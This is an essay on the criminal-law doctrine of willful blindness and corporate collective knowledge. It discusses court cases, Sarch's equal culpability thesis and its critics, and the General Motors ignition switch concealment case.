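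In one hypothetical case, an engineer simulates a collision ten times and the tank tears in eight of them. The company has booked a real crash test for June, but the safety director reads the simulation report, cancels the test and tells the engineer he does not want a result in the file. Cancelling the test for that reason is a deliberate action on almost any reading of *Global-Tech*.

A prosecutor would still have to prove what the director believed. If earlier simulations had predicted failures that never appeared in real crashes, he might honestly have thought that the tank would hold. He would not then be willfully blind, even if a more careful director would have been alarmed. If instead the simulation was so reliable that he already knew the tank would fail, the company would be concealing a known defect, and the prosecutor would not need the doctrine.

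In another version, nobody at the company thinks of testing the tank. In the closest case, *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc.*, Kennedy (1985) reversed the convictions of a company and its scrap yard manager, William Knick, for mishandling capacitors, electrical components that contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. Knick's head office had warned him about PCBs in transformers but not in capacitors. He left leaking capacitors in plain view even though he knew federal investigators were looking into the yard, which suggested that he did not know what was in them. Kennedy held that negligently failing to enquire is not willful blindness.

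The van company would have the same defence if its engineers never suspected a problem with the tank. The company might be negligent, but it would lack the belief that the doctrine requires. The defence would be weaker if several engineers suspected a problem but kept quiet because they knew the director disliked bad news. A court would then have to decide whose belief counts as the company's.

The case is hardest when money runs out. The safety director believes the tank will probably fail and wants to test it, but the laboratory has spent its budget, so he postpones the test until the next financial year. The van goes on sale in the meantime.

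The Ninth Circuit considered practical obstacles of this kind in *United States v. Heredia*. Carmen Heredia drove through a checkpoint with 349 pounds of marijuana in the boot of her aunt's car. She said she had become suspicious only after the last motorway exit, when it was too dangerous to stop and look. Kozinski (2007) wrote for the majority that a person who fails to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or having no meaningful choice has not acted deliberately. But the majority refused to require proof that a defendant had avoided the truth in order to have a defence later, as Kennedy had in the scrapyard case.

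Judge Andrew Kleinfeld thought the majority's list of excuses too short. He pointed out that FedEx accepts parcels without opening them, to save time and money and to avoid offending customers, although it must know that a few contain drugs. He feared that the majority's rule made FedEx guilty of a felony. Kozinski replied that if only a tiny proportion of parcels contain drugs, it is not highly probable that any particular parcel does. He added that if a parcel leaked white powder and FedEx carried it without checking, the company might be liable, and rightly so.

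The van looks more like the leaking parcel, since the director already thinks that this particular tank will probably fail. A lack of money may explain why he could not test it in June, but not why the company sold the van untested. The company could have delayed the launch, whereas Heredia said she could not safely stop the car. Even so, a court that requires an active effort to avoid knowledge might well acquit the director, because he wanted the test. He would be reckless, but a rule that requires knowledge would not cover recklessness.

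### The False Claims Act

Some statutes define knowledge broadly enough to include deliberate avoidance. The federal False Claims Act makes companies pay damages and penalties if they knowingly submit false claims for government money. It defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether information is true. A plaintiff does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

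In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under this definition depends on what the defendant actually believed, rather than on what a reasonable person could have believed. Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to government health programmes. Whistleblowers alleged that the chains reported their higher retail prices, although many customers paid discounted ones, and that they believed at the time that this was wrong. The Seventh Circuit had ruled for the chains because their reports were accurate under a reasonable reading of "usual and customary", whatever the chains had actually thought.

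The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside, holding that the definition concerns what the defendant knew and believed when it submitted the claim, rather than what a reasonable person might have believed. A company that thinks its claim is false therefore can't defend itself later with a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers devised for the trial. The court described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm it. Both parts of that description are easier to meet than the requirements in *Global-Tech*, because a substantial risk can be well short of a high probability and a person can avoid taking a step by doing nothing.

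Suppose the van company sells vans to the Army and certifies on each invoice that the fuel tank meets the Army's crash standard. The director who cancelled the test would probably fall under deliberate ignorance. The one who ran out of money would probably fall under reckless disregard, because he knew of a serious risk that the certificate was false and let the company send the invoices anyway. If nobody at the company had ever suspected the tank, a claim against the company would be much harder to win. The court left open whether it could ever be enough that the risk was so obvious the company should have noticed it.

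The statute applies only when someone makes a false claim for government money. If the company skips the crash test and tells the Army on the invoice that it has not tested the tank, it has made no false statement about the tank, and the Army can decide whether to buy the vans.

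## Whether avoiding knowledge is as blameworthy as having it

The False Claims Act holds a company that deliberately stayed ignorant liable as if it had known. Most criminal statutes that require knowledge don't mention ignorance, so judges need a reason to apply them to willfully blind defendants. They usually rely on the *equal culpability thesis*, the claim that a person who avoids learning a fact is as blameworthy as one who acts knowing it. Philosophers of criminal law have tested this claim against a range of examples, and several have concluded that it is true only in some of them.

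Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines a chief executive who suspects that middle managers at his company, CarCo, are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on finishing the new headquarters instead, and never to mention the subject to him again. The managers are faking the tests. If prosecutors charge him with aiding the fraud, he can truthfully say that he only suspected it, but few people would blame him much less than if he had known.

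### The argument for equal blame

Sarch calls the CarCo executive *willfully ignorant* because he has serious suspicions and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to learn more. Another chief executive might allow the same fraud in the same circumstances and for the same profit, but know about it from reading the faked reports. According to the thesis, the willfully ignorant executive is at least as culpable as the one who read the reports. Sarch thinks it is suspicion enough to believe there is a 30–40% chance of fraud, though that is probably less than the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires.

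Someone who avoided knowledge must be compared with someone who had it in the same situation, because it is too easy to find a person who knew and was hardly to blame. Sarch's example is a secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud she knows about. An accountant who is slightly lazy about checking a client's books may be as culpable as she is, but that does not justify convicting him as if he knew the client was a fraudster.

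The argument for the thesis has four premises:

1. A person is culpable for an act to the extent that it shows too little regard for other people's legally protected interests.
2. Someone who suspects a fact and acts anyway shows too little regard, but more than someone who acts knowing it.
3. Someone who has also deliberately avoided finding out shows less regard than someone who merely suspects.
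4. Avoiding the truth adds at least as much blame as knowing it would have added.

Many philosophers accept some version of the premise about regard for others. Simons argues that knowledge is worse than suspicion because a courier who is almost certain he is carrying drugs goes ahead despite a much greater risk than one who thinks there is a 20% chance that he is.

Avoiding the truth plausibly makes a person more culpable, because he could have protected others by checking and chose not to. Simons calls willful blindness a "recklessness plus" doctrine and compares it to the rule that treats some extremely reckless killings as murder. But avoiding knowledge is as blameworthy as having it only if the avoidance adds enough blame to make up for the missing knowledge, and it does not always do so.

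### When the ignorant person is less to blame

Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017) includes a counterexample about a mother, Patty, who agrees to transport a crate for her son. She suspects that it contains something illegal, but they have only recently repaired their relationship and she fears that asking would damage it again, so she doesn't ask. If the crate contains drugs, she has done something reckless. But a mother who knew about the drugs would be more culpable, since Patty is less sure of the facts and has a fairly decent reason for not asking.

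A defender of the thesis could reply that Patty isn't willfully ignorant, because her aim is peace with her son, not ignorance. Sarch answers that she wants ignorance as a means to peace. A man who kills his uncle for an inheritance still kills him on purpose.

In similar examples, asking would be dangerous or improper. A landlord may suspect that his tenant is making drugs but fear for his family if he looks into it. Simons also describes two cases from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in which professional obligations prevent an investigation. In one, a lawyer has doubts about a client's planned testimony, and in the other, a doctor suspects that a patient is reselling his medicine. The unrestricted thesis covers every willfully ignorant person, so one convincing counterexample defeats it.

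### Three ways to narrow the thesis

Douglas Husak and Craig Callender proposed in 1994 defining willful ignorance partly by motive. They count a person as willfully ignorant if he has good reason to think something is true, fails to check by quick and ordinary means, and wants to stay ignorant so that he can escape blame or liability if caught. Patty lacks this motive, so the definition excludes her. Several federal appeals courts have also required this motive, but Husak and Callender favoured punishing willfully ignorant defendants less than knowing ones.

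The definition also excludes the CarCo executive if he was thinking only of his headquarters. Sarch cites court decisions about an employer who stayed ignorant to keep a job going and a man who stayed ignorant of tax fraud to get and keep clients. Putting profit ahead of other people's safety seems no better than wanting an alibi. Simons suggests a broader test that might cover such cases, under which the person must have had a "highly culpable reason" for not investigating. Courts would then need a way to decide which reasons are culpable enough.

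David Luban and Alan Michaels asked instead what the person would have done if he had known. Luban's worst case is the "fox", who intends to do wrong and arranges his own ignorance only to prepare a defence. He would have gone ahead even if he had known, so his ignorance hardly seems to count in his favour. Patty would have refused to take the crate if she had been certain about it, so she is less culpable than someone who knew.

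This test wrongly blames people for things they haven't done. Sarch borrows the example of Deborah, who drives within the speed limit on a Sunday. She is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought it was far more dangerous than it is. Her callousness is a character flaw, but it does not make her drive reckless.

The test can also be too lenient. Suppose the heater company's engineer knows he could never bring himself to ship a heater he had watched burn, so he cancels the safety trial so that he can ship it. Because he would have stopped if he had known about the fire, the test counts in his favour, even though he used his ignorance to get around his own conscience.

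Hellman proposes asking whether the person was justified in staying ignorant. Good reasons in his circumstances count even if he wasn't thinking of them. Her test works well for the lawyer, the doctor and the frightened landlord, but a person can lack a justification and still be much less culpable than someone who knew. Simons describes Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that suspects its medicine harms a small number of patients but decides against a study because the delay would deprive many others of a large and immediate benefit. Even if that decision was wrong, it was a close call, and selling the drug while *knowing* that those patients would suffer severe harm would be worse.

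### Sarch's duty to find out

Sarch's solution is to measure how bad the failure to investigate was. He argues that people have a *duty to reasonably inform themselves* before they do something risky. The duty applies only to someone who is planning an act and already believes that it carries a substantial and unjustified risk. That person must either take reasonable steps to learn more or drop the plan. Weightier considerations can override the duty, for example if investigating would be too harmful or burdensome.

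In one of Sarch's examples, Brad plans to burn down a building. If he suspects that someone is inside and could check by looking through a window, he has a duty to look. He breaches that duty by not looking, and if he then lights the fire, he also recklessly endangers anyone inside. Brad might try to avoid the duty by refusing to make up his mind until the last moment. Sarch replies that Brad would still be planning to burn the building down, with "a generous helping of self-deception".

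The case is different if Laura has to burn down a building to stop a fire from reaching a town, and has no time to search it without neglecting other precautions. The risk she takes is justified, so Sarch thinks the duty may not arise at all.

Sarch then considers the failure to investigate and the reckless act together, and uses a *principle of lenity* to decide how much disregard for others they show. Under this principle, an act shows only as much disregard as it takes to explain why a rational and otherwise well-motivated person would do it. It takes little disregard to explain why a mother avoids a question that could lead to her losing her son, but a lot more to explain why a chief executive with money to spare prefers a fancy headquarters to finding out about a fraud.

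Sarch therefore restricts the equal culpability thesis to people who commit a "sufficiently culpable" breach of the duty. He gives no formula for "sufficiently", but presumably the breach must be more culpable if the person thought there was a 30% chance of the incriminating fact than if they were 90% sure of it. The failure to investigate must also show disregard for the same interests that the crime protects. For example, a court cannot count a courier's tax evasion towards his knowing about the drugs in his car, even if the evasion makes him a worse person.

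### Repeated recklessness and convenient inattention

Some people keep themselves ignorant without quite deciding to. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, worries particularly about lawyers and accountants, who have an incentive not to notice a client's fraud. Suppose an accountant skips a step in his review of a client's books because he is busy. He realises he might now miss a fraud, but that is not his aim. Doing this once is reckless about his own ignorance, but if he does it every quarter for three years, Sarch would allow a court to treat him as knowing about the fraud, provided his conduct as a whole is as culpable as knowing misconduct. Sarch's reason is that doing something wrong repeatedly takes more disregard for others than doing it once.

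Sarch also discusses motivated ignorance in people who are not fully aware of a risk. In one of his examples, a host ought to realise that his salad dressing may contain seafood, but his dislike of a guest with a seafood allergy subconsciously keeps the danger from occurring to him. The host is negligent rather than willfully ignorant, because he never suspected the danger. Sarch thinks the law should treat some egregious cases of this kind as recklessness, but not as knowledge. He also argues that no form of ignorance can by itself substitute for purpose, because being willing to let harm happen is not the same as aiming at it. He makes a parallel argument about companies whose employees keep information from one another.

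### Objections to Sarch's account

One worry is that breaching a duty to find out sounds like negligence, since negligent people are those who should have found out. Sarch replies that his duty applies only to people who already suspect something. The philosopher Victor Tadros proposes a duty that also covers people with no suspicions, and Sarch agrees that breaching that duty is sometimes just negligence.

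The reply works for Brad, who knows about the window, but less well for a man who suspects that someone is in the building and negligently fails to notice the window. In his 2017 article on equal culpability, Sarch says the duty covers steps a person reasonably should know about, so this man breaches it. But he has not *deliberately* failed to look, so by Sarch's own definition he is not willfully ignorant, and a court should not treat him as if he knew.

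Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, fears that a lot of ordinary recklessness would count as knowledge under Sarch's account. He asks whether an arsonist would count as knowing that someone was in a building unless she had checked every room. Sarch can answer that she need only take reasonable steps to check, and that a minor failure to do so would not count as knowledge. But many reckless people could easily have checked. A driver who suspects that his brakes are failing can test them in ten seconds. If he doesn't, it would often be hard to tell whether he deliberately declined to test them or just didn't bother.

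Child also thinks willful ignorance and knowledge involve different kinds of wrong, even when they are equally serious. Someone who avoids the facts is evading a hard decision about whether to break the law, whereas someone who knows the facts has made that decision. Child would create separate offences, or add willful ignorance to existing ones as a distinct mental state, so that courts could punish it severely without calling it knowledge.

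In *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Agule reaches a similar conclusion through a dilemma. If the law already punishes the reckless version of a crime, a judge can simply give a willfully ignorant defendant a longer sentence. If it doesn't, the defendant had no fair warning that "knowingly" would cover him. Charles Jewell, the courier with marijuana hidden behind his rear seat, had no such warning, since Agule could find no law against carrying drugs recklessly. Sarch proposes that legislatures write the doctrine into their statutes. That would give people notice, but Agule points out that the law would still treat people as knowing what they don't.

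For his other objection, Agule imagines that Jewell picks up the car in Ensenada, more than 100 km from the border, and has no way to discover what is hidden in it. During a drive of nearly two hours, Jewell thinks several times that the car very probably contains contraband, and each time he keeps going. This shows more disregard than a drive of a few minutes would. If the blame for each missed chance to stop adds up, he might eventually be as culpable as a courier who knew, even though he never avoided any knowledge. Agule thinks it would be wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge. Sarch could limit his account to failures to investigate, but he would then need to explain what makes those failures special beyond the amount of disregard they show.

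Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, questions the underlying theory of culpability. Sarch thinks motives generally should not affect whether a person is guilty, but Webster points out that judges consider motives in sentencing, partly because motives affect how much blame a person deserves. She also objects to the principle of lenity. Sarch defends it because the state is far more powerful than the people it punishes, but that power has no bearing on how much disregard a person showed.

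Sarch's 2017 article describes legal culpability as a simplified version of moral blame. This explains why the two can differ, but it also weakens his claim that moral blame supports the legal doctrine. The duty to find out may not depend on his theory, since someone who thinks motives matter can also believe that Brad should have looked through the window. The two views would differ on people who have a good reason for not knowing but don't care about that reason.

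### Good reasons for not knowing

Medical researchers often avoid knowledge on purpose. In a *blinded* trial, doctors do not know which patients are receiving the drug and which a dummy pill, because knowing could bias their judgement. Suppose a doctor running such a trial begins to suspect that the drug causes internal bleeding. She could find out more by looking up which patients are taking it, but she does not.

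Husak and Callender's definition excludes the doctor, since she isn't trying to escape liability. Luban and Michaels's test could give the wrong answer. If she is so ambitious that she would have carried on even knowing about the bleeding, this counts against her, although she was right not to break the code. Hellman would ask whether the blinding was justified, and it was. On Sarch's account, the doctor can meet her duty by reporting her suspicion to an independent committee that is allowed to see the code. A manufacturer that tells the committee not to look at bleeding can't blame the blinding for its own ignorance.

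Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. It gives Hellman's lawyer a reason to be careful about what she asks, but it mostly keeps information from outsiders. Suppose a manager at the heater company sends a fire test straight to the company's lawyer and asks not to hear the result. Privilege may explain why the regulator cannot read the lawyer's advice, but not why the manager would not want to know whether his heaters catch fire.

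Privacy rules out some ways of finding out but not others. A doctor who suspects that a patient is selling his pills should not search the patient's home, but he can ask how the treatment is going or prescribe fewer pills at a time. Suppose the doctor doesn't care about privacy and is glad of an excuse not to find out. Hellman would still consider him justified in not searching, because the patient's privacy matters whatever the doctor thinks of it. Husak and Callender would count his wish for an excuse against him. Hellman's answer seems better here, since a doctor who did care about privacy should not have searched either. But it doesn't justify also avoiding questions that respect the patient's privacy.

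Some tests are themselves dangerous. Suppose the heater company suspects that a burning casing gives off lethal fumes. It does not breach Sarch's duty by declining to expose people to the fumes to find out, but it could still burn a casing in a sealed chamber and measure the gases. If even that were too dangerous, the company would have a good reason for its ignorance but not for selling the heaters. Selling them anyway would be reckless, but less culpable than selling them knowing the fumes could kill.

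## Knowledge scattered through a company, and the General Motors ignition switch

For each of Sarch's arsonists and couriers, a court only has to decide what one person believed. In a company, thousands of people may each hold a piece of the relevant knowledge. Suppose an engineer at the heater company knows that the casing reaches 150°C, and a buyer knows that the new plastic softens at 140°C. If they never talk, neither expects a fire, although between them they have the facts to predict one. Courts disagree about whether the company then knows that its heater is dangerous.

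### One employee who knew

American courts normally look for one person with the guilty state of mind. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors must therefore prove that at least one employee met every element of the offence, including the required state of mind, as Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026).

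They give the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that his company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but it may escape conviction because neither employee knowingly lied.

The doctrine of *collective knowledge* departs from the normal rule by treating a corporation as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it. Under this doctrine, the company in the example knew both that it had signed the certificate and that it had a conflict.

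### The Bank of New England

The leading case concerns James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* describes how, on 31 occasions, he withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing two to four cheques, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the bank did not report his.

The bank stood trial for willfully failing to file the reports. The judge told jurors that if one employee knew one facet of the reporting requirement and other employees knew other facets, "the bank knows them all". In 1987 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the conviction and approved the instruction. The court considered such an instruction necessary for a large company with a "compartmentalized structure". Otherwise a bank could handle millions of dollars without legally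 knowing about it, by dividing the work among enough employees.

The conviction may not have depended on the doctrine. The offence required intent to break the law as well as knowledge, and Nyquist and colleagues point out that the court looked for this intent in one person. A head teller had received a memo about the reporting rule and knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but she once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". That is enough to convict the bank under the normal rule, at least for that withdrawal. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, the court also accepted that a corporation can act willfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations.

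### Pooled knowledge and pooled intent

Pooling knowledge attributes to a company the facts that its employees know. Courts have generally refused to go further and pool intent, which would give the company a guilty purpose that none of its employees had. In the certificate example, a court that pooled intent could find that the company meant to deceive the agency, even though both employees were honest.

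Some courts have refused to pool even knowledge, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, did in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, known as SAIC, had two contracts to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling and releasing radioactive materials. The government sued it under the False Claims Act for allegedly concealing conflicts of interest, and a jury awarded the government $6.49 million. The appeals court threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given a collective-knowledge instruction (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

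The False Claims Act can already impose liability without actual knowledge. The D.C. Circuit thought that pooling employees' knowledge would add liability for "loose constructive knowledge", with triple damages, and would let a plaintiff assemble "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who had never been in contact. The heater company's engineer and buyer are like those officials. Neither ignored a warning, and each did his job properly.

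The clearest dispute about pooled intent arose in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, under the Pipeline Safety Act. Prosecutors told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that PG&E could willfully break the law through the actions of all its employees. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had combined the intent of different employees. The court refused in December 2015, holding that the grand jury could consider whether employees' knowledge of a legal duty and their disregard of it together showed a willful violation by the company.

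This is weak support for pooled intent, although some lawyers read it as an endorsement. A judge can dismiss an indictment for a mistake in the grand jury proceedings only if the mistake harmed the defendant, so the court did not have to decide whether the prosecutors' theory would be good enough at trial. In July 2016, the same court told the trial jury that it could find PG&E willful only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

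The 2015 ruling relied on older cases in which a company had a specific legal duty, judges read "willfully" to include reckless disregard or plain indifference, and the facts suggested more than an innocent mistake. In one, from 1974, a trucking company's employees collectively knew it was breaking safety rules, and the company did nothing. Pooling the employees' knowledge is easier to defend there, because the company had been told what to look for.

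The US Department of Justice has since moved away from these theories. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In December he and Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions. In March 2026 Nyquist and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, wrote that they expected little practical change because pooled knowledge had rarely decided a criminal case. They warned that the time limit for bringing charges can outlast the administration that set the policy.

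### Deliberate silos

A company may divide knowledge because its work is complicated, or because it does not want anyone to know all the facts. The rulings against pooling employees' knowledge protect the first kind of company better than the second. In False Claims Act cases, courts have accepted in principle that a company could be deliberately indifferent to the truth if its structure kept it from learning the facts.

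Suppose the heater company's director suspects that the casing and the plastic are incompatible, so he forbids the two teams to share data. A court may not need to pool the employees' knowledge, because the director himself might be willfully blind, and his state of mind would count as the company's. The case is harder when there is no such director, but every manager restricts information a little, to save time or avoid an awkward meeting, and after ten years the engineer has no way of reaching the buyer.

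Sarch extends his account of people who avoid knowledge to companies like this. It suggests a restricted form of the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a court would treat a company as knowing only if its failure to bring the information together was about as blameworthy as knowledge would have been. A company whose engineer and buyer happened never to meet would not be treated as knowing, but one that had repeatedly ignored warnings that its departments weren't sharing information might be. Blame would be hard to measure, because the court would have to assess hundreds of small decisions by people who have mostly left the company.

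### GM's switch, 2001–2005

Between 2002 and 2007, General Motors (GM) made small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A spring-loaded plunger was supposed to hold the key in the "Run" position. If a driver's knee bumped the key, it could slip to "Accessory" or "Off" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

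GM later accepted a detailed statement of facts about the switch, which prosecutors filed with *United States of America v. $900,000,000 in United States Currency* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015). The statement identifies employees by job title and describes scattered knowledge, avoidance and concealment at different dates.

*2002: approval of the switch (scattered knowledge).* GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key out of Run. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly came back "Not OK". The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on because he did not want to delay production or harm the switch's electrical performance. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion that year, and later in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other models.

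GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He testified in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014) that one engineer approved the switch, and that the people who investigated the Cobalt did not find out until 2013. Under the normal rule, GM arguably knew from 2002 that the switch was below specification, because this engineer knew it as part of his job. But a part can miss its specification without being dangerous, and nothing in GM's admissions suggests that the engineer was thinking about airbags.

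*2004–2005 (scattered knowledge).* Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported that the cars cut out on the road. GM opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without changing anything, saying that none of the fixes was "an acceptable business case". One rejected improvement to the key would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager objected that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that cost should not matter. In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then told a newspaper that it did not believe this was a safety issue.

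The engineers who made that judgement did not realise that a switched-off ignition also disabled the airbags. Other GM employees had understood the connection by 2001, since the module that controls the airbags loses power along with everything else. Pooling the two groups' knowledge would give GM both facts it needed, but somebody would still have to draw the conclusion. That step was so short that the GM case strongly supports the collective knowledge doctrine, but a company cannot hide a danger that none of its employees has recognised.

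Critics reply that GM should have recognized the danger even without considering the airbags. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out that senior GM managers had approved a safety recall of two other models in May 2004 because they could stall. GM had also lost a court case in the 1970s over a defect that stopped cars on the road. This is good evidence that GM knew stalling could be dangerous. But the engineers' view had some support from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. car-safety regulator, which agreed at the time that stalls were not necessarily safety issues.

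*Concealment (2005).* According to Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, GM used the word "stall" in a February 2005 notice warning its dealers about the problem, but left it out of a more formal bulletin later that year. The senior manager of product investigations, the group responsible for problems with cars already on the road, had ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He knew customers would say "stall", and a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin.

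The bulletin was a half-truth, because its phrase "inadvertent turning off" was accurate but chosen to keep the regulator from noticing the stalls. It was not hiding the airbag failures, which the product investigations group does not seem to have understood in 2005. Over the next nine years, only about 430 customers received the key insert the bulletin offered.

### A hidden repair and a slow investigation, 2006–2011

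In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a longer plunger, which made the key harder to turn. Against GM's normal practice, he ordered that the part number stay the same. This concealed the change within GM, because nobody could then tell a good switch from a bad one without taking it apart.

This confused GM's investigators for years, because later cars that apparently had the same switch did much better in the crash data. In early 2012, an investigator asked the engineer about changes to the switch, and he denied that there had been any relevant ones. He denied it again under oath in April 2013, after a lawyer suing GM showed him X-rays of a short plunger and a long one. The next day he dismantled two switches and saw the difference.

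If he had forgotten the change, his denials were false but not lies. He kept the old part number deliberately, and that hid the repair whatever his reason. Other engineers knew about the repair, and one had recorded it in a March 2007 note on another problem with the Ion, but that information never reached the people investigating the airbags.

*2007–2011: crashes without airbags (scattered knowledge, then possible avoidance).* Two teenagers died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in October 2006. A police officer's report in February 2007 concluded that the ignition appeared to have been in Accessory, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Researchers at Indiana University, using GM's own bulletin, reached a similar view that April.

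NHTSA asked GM about the airbags that spring. GM assigned an engineer to track the crashes, and product investigations briefly took up the issue but did not pursue it. By early 2011 some GM lawyers knew that several cases involved an ignition "anomaly", though nobody at GM had yet traced it to low torque. They arranged an unusual meeting with product investigations in July. Before the meeting, the senior manager who had removed the word "stall" called the problem "ugly" and predicted "a difficult investigation". The investigator he appointed had made little progress by the following March.

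Whether this was avoidance depends on why the product investigations unit was so slow. The manager's remark shows that he expected trouble, but not that he stalled the inquiry to avoid learning the answer. Valukas found no sense of urgency. Fear may also have contributed. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that some employees told his investigators they were reluctant to raise safety concerns, and that a few mentioned retaliation.

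*Undated: meetings without notes (avoidance).* Several employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* links this to 2008 training that taught some GM staff which words and phrases to avoid in writing. The investigators found no order against taking notes, and Valukas called the supposed order an urban myth.

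People who took no notes still heard what their colleagues said, so they were avoiding a record of the danger rather than knowledge of it. But a company relies on records to inform employees who weren't in the room. Without those records, each new investigator had to start again, and it became harder to establish later who had known what.

### Twenty months of silence, 2012–2014

*Spring 2012 (knowledge, then concealment).* In March 2012 a group of GM employees visited a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how little effort it took to turn a Cobalt's key. The group bought scales for weighing fish at a bait and tackle shop, measured the force, and found it unusually low. An electrical engineer then found the 2005 bulletin and reported that the switch was probably disabling the airbags. His boss passed this on to the senior manager of product investigations and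 to the GM lawyer who advised on safety recalls. In May the engineers returned with better equipment and confirmed that the force was below specification in most of the 2003–2007 cars they tested.

Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. GM told the agency about the switch on 7 February 2014, about 20 months later.

During that time GM's staff genuinely did not know why later cars seemed unaffected, and they had not settled on a remedy. They wanted enough replacement parts and a complete explanation before they announced a recall. But they already knew that a large group of cars had a deadly defect, and GM had to report it even if its full extent was uncertain.

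GM's procedures made delay easier. Only a committee of three vice-presidents could decide that a safety defect existed, and no employee could report one to NHTSA without that decision. Until November 2013, staff kept the matter "offline", outside the process that led to the committee, so the committee had not considered a defect that individual employees knew about. If a company's knowledge depended only on its official decisions, GM could have postponed the five-day deadline indefinitely.

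One step looks like deliberate compartmentalisation. In May 2013 the safety lawyer authorised hiring an outside expert to study the switches for a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Georgia. The product investigators had asked for an expert, but they joined no meetings with him until GM had settled the case, and their own investigator understood that he should wait. The expert confirmed the change in the plunger by July. GM settled in August for $5 million, and its formal recall process began only after the supplier produced documents in October about the change.

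GM was also misleading NHTSA about how it dealt with defects. In October 2012 its staff, including its safety director, told the regulator that GM's recall process was prompt and methodical. In July 2013 a NHTSA official complained that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". GM responded in November with a slide presentation, in which it said that in 2012 it had taken an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a problem entered the formal process. Even if the average was right, the presentation was a half-truth, because staff had kept the most serious case out of that process for well over a year.

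Meanwhile GM dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch, under certificates stating that the dealers had checked components including the ignition system. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt left the road and its airbag failed to inflate. The car's data recorder showed the ignition in the Accessory position.

### Incompetence or cover-up

Valukas delivered his report in May 2014, after interviewing more than 230 witnesses and collecting 41 million documents. In *GM CEO Mary Barra's Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*, Barra (2014) told staff that the report revealed "no conspiracy by the corporation to cover up the facts". She described a company that worked in silos and "a pattern of incompetence and neglect". GM removed fifteen employees and disciplined five others.

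In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. It agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if GM complied. Prosecutors needed a fraud or concealment offence because Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline.

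Barra's description fits much of the period before 2012, when many employees knew part of the problem and few tried to put the parts together. It does not fit the next 20 months, when the safety director and the safety lawyer were among those who knew about the defect. Prosecutors could then attribute knowledge to GM in the normal way, without combining what different employees knew. Her wording allows for this to some extent, since employees can conceal a defect without any conspiracy "by the corporation", though customers and regulators would have been just as misled.

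The charges cover conduct from spring 2012 because, according to prosecutors, GM's staff knew by then that the switch could disable the airbags. Responsibility for events before July 2009 is a separate question, because GM went bankrupt that year and a new company bought its assets. Under the 2015 agreement, the new company's admissions are not meant to imply responsibility for what the old one did or knew.

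The Center for Auto Safety thought Valukas had produced "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Besides citing the earlier stalling recall, it complained that he had ignored about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries in the recalled cars, which GM had filed with NHTSA. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that he did not investigate why GM chose the short plunger in 2001 over the safer long one. Nader, the consumer advocate who co-founded the group, called the affair an "institutional cover-up".

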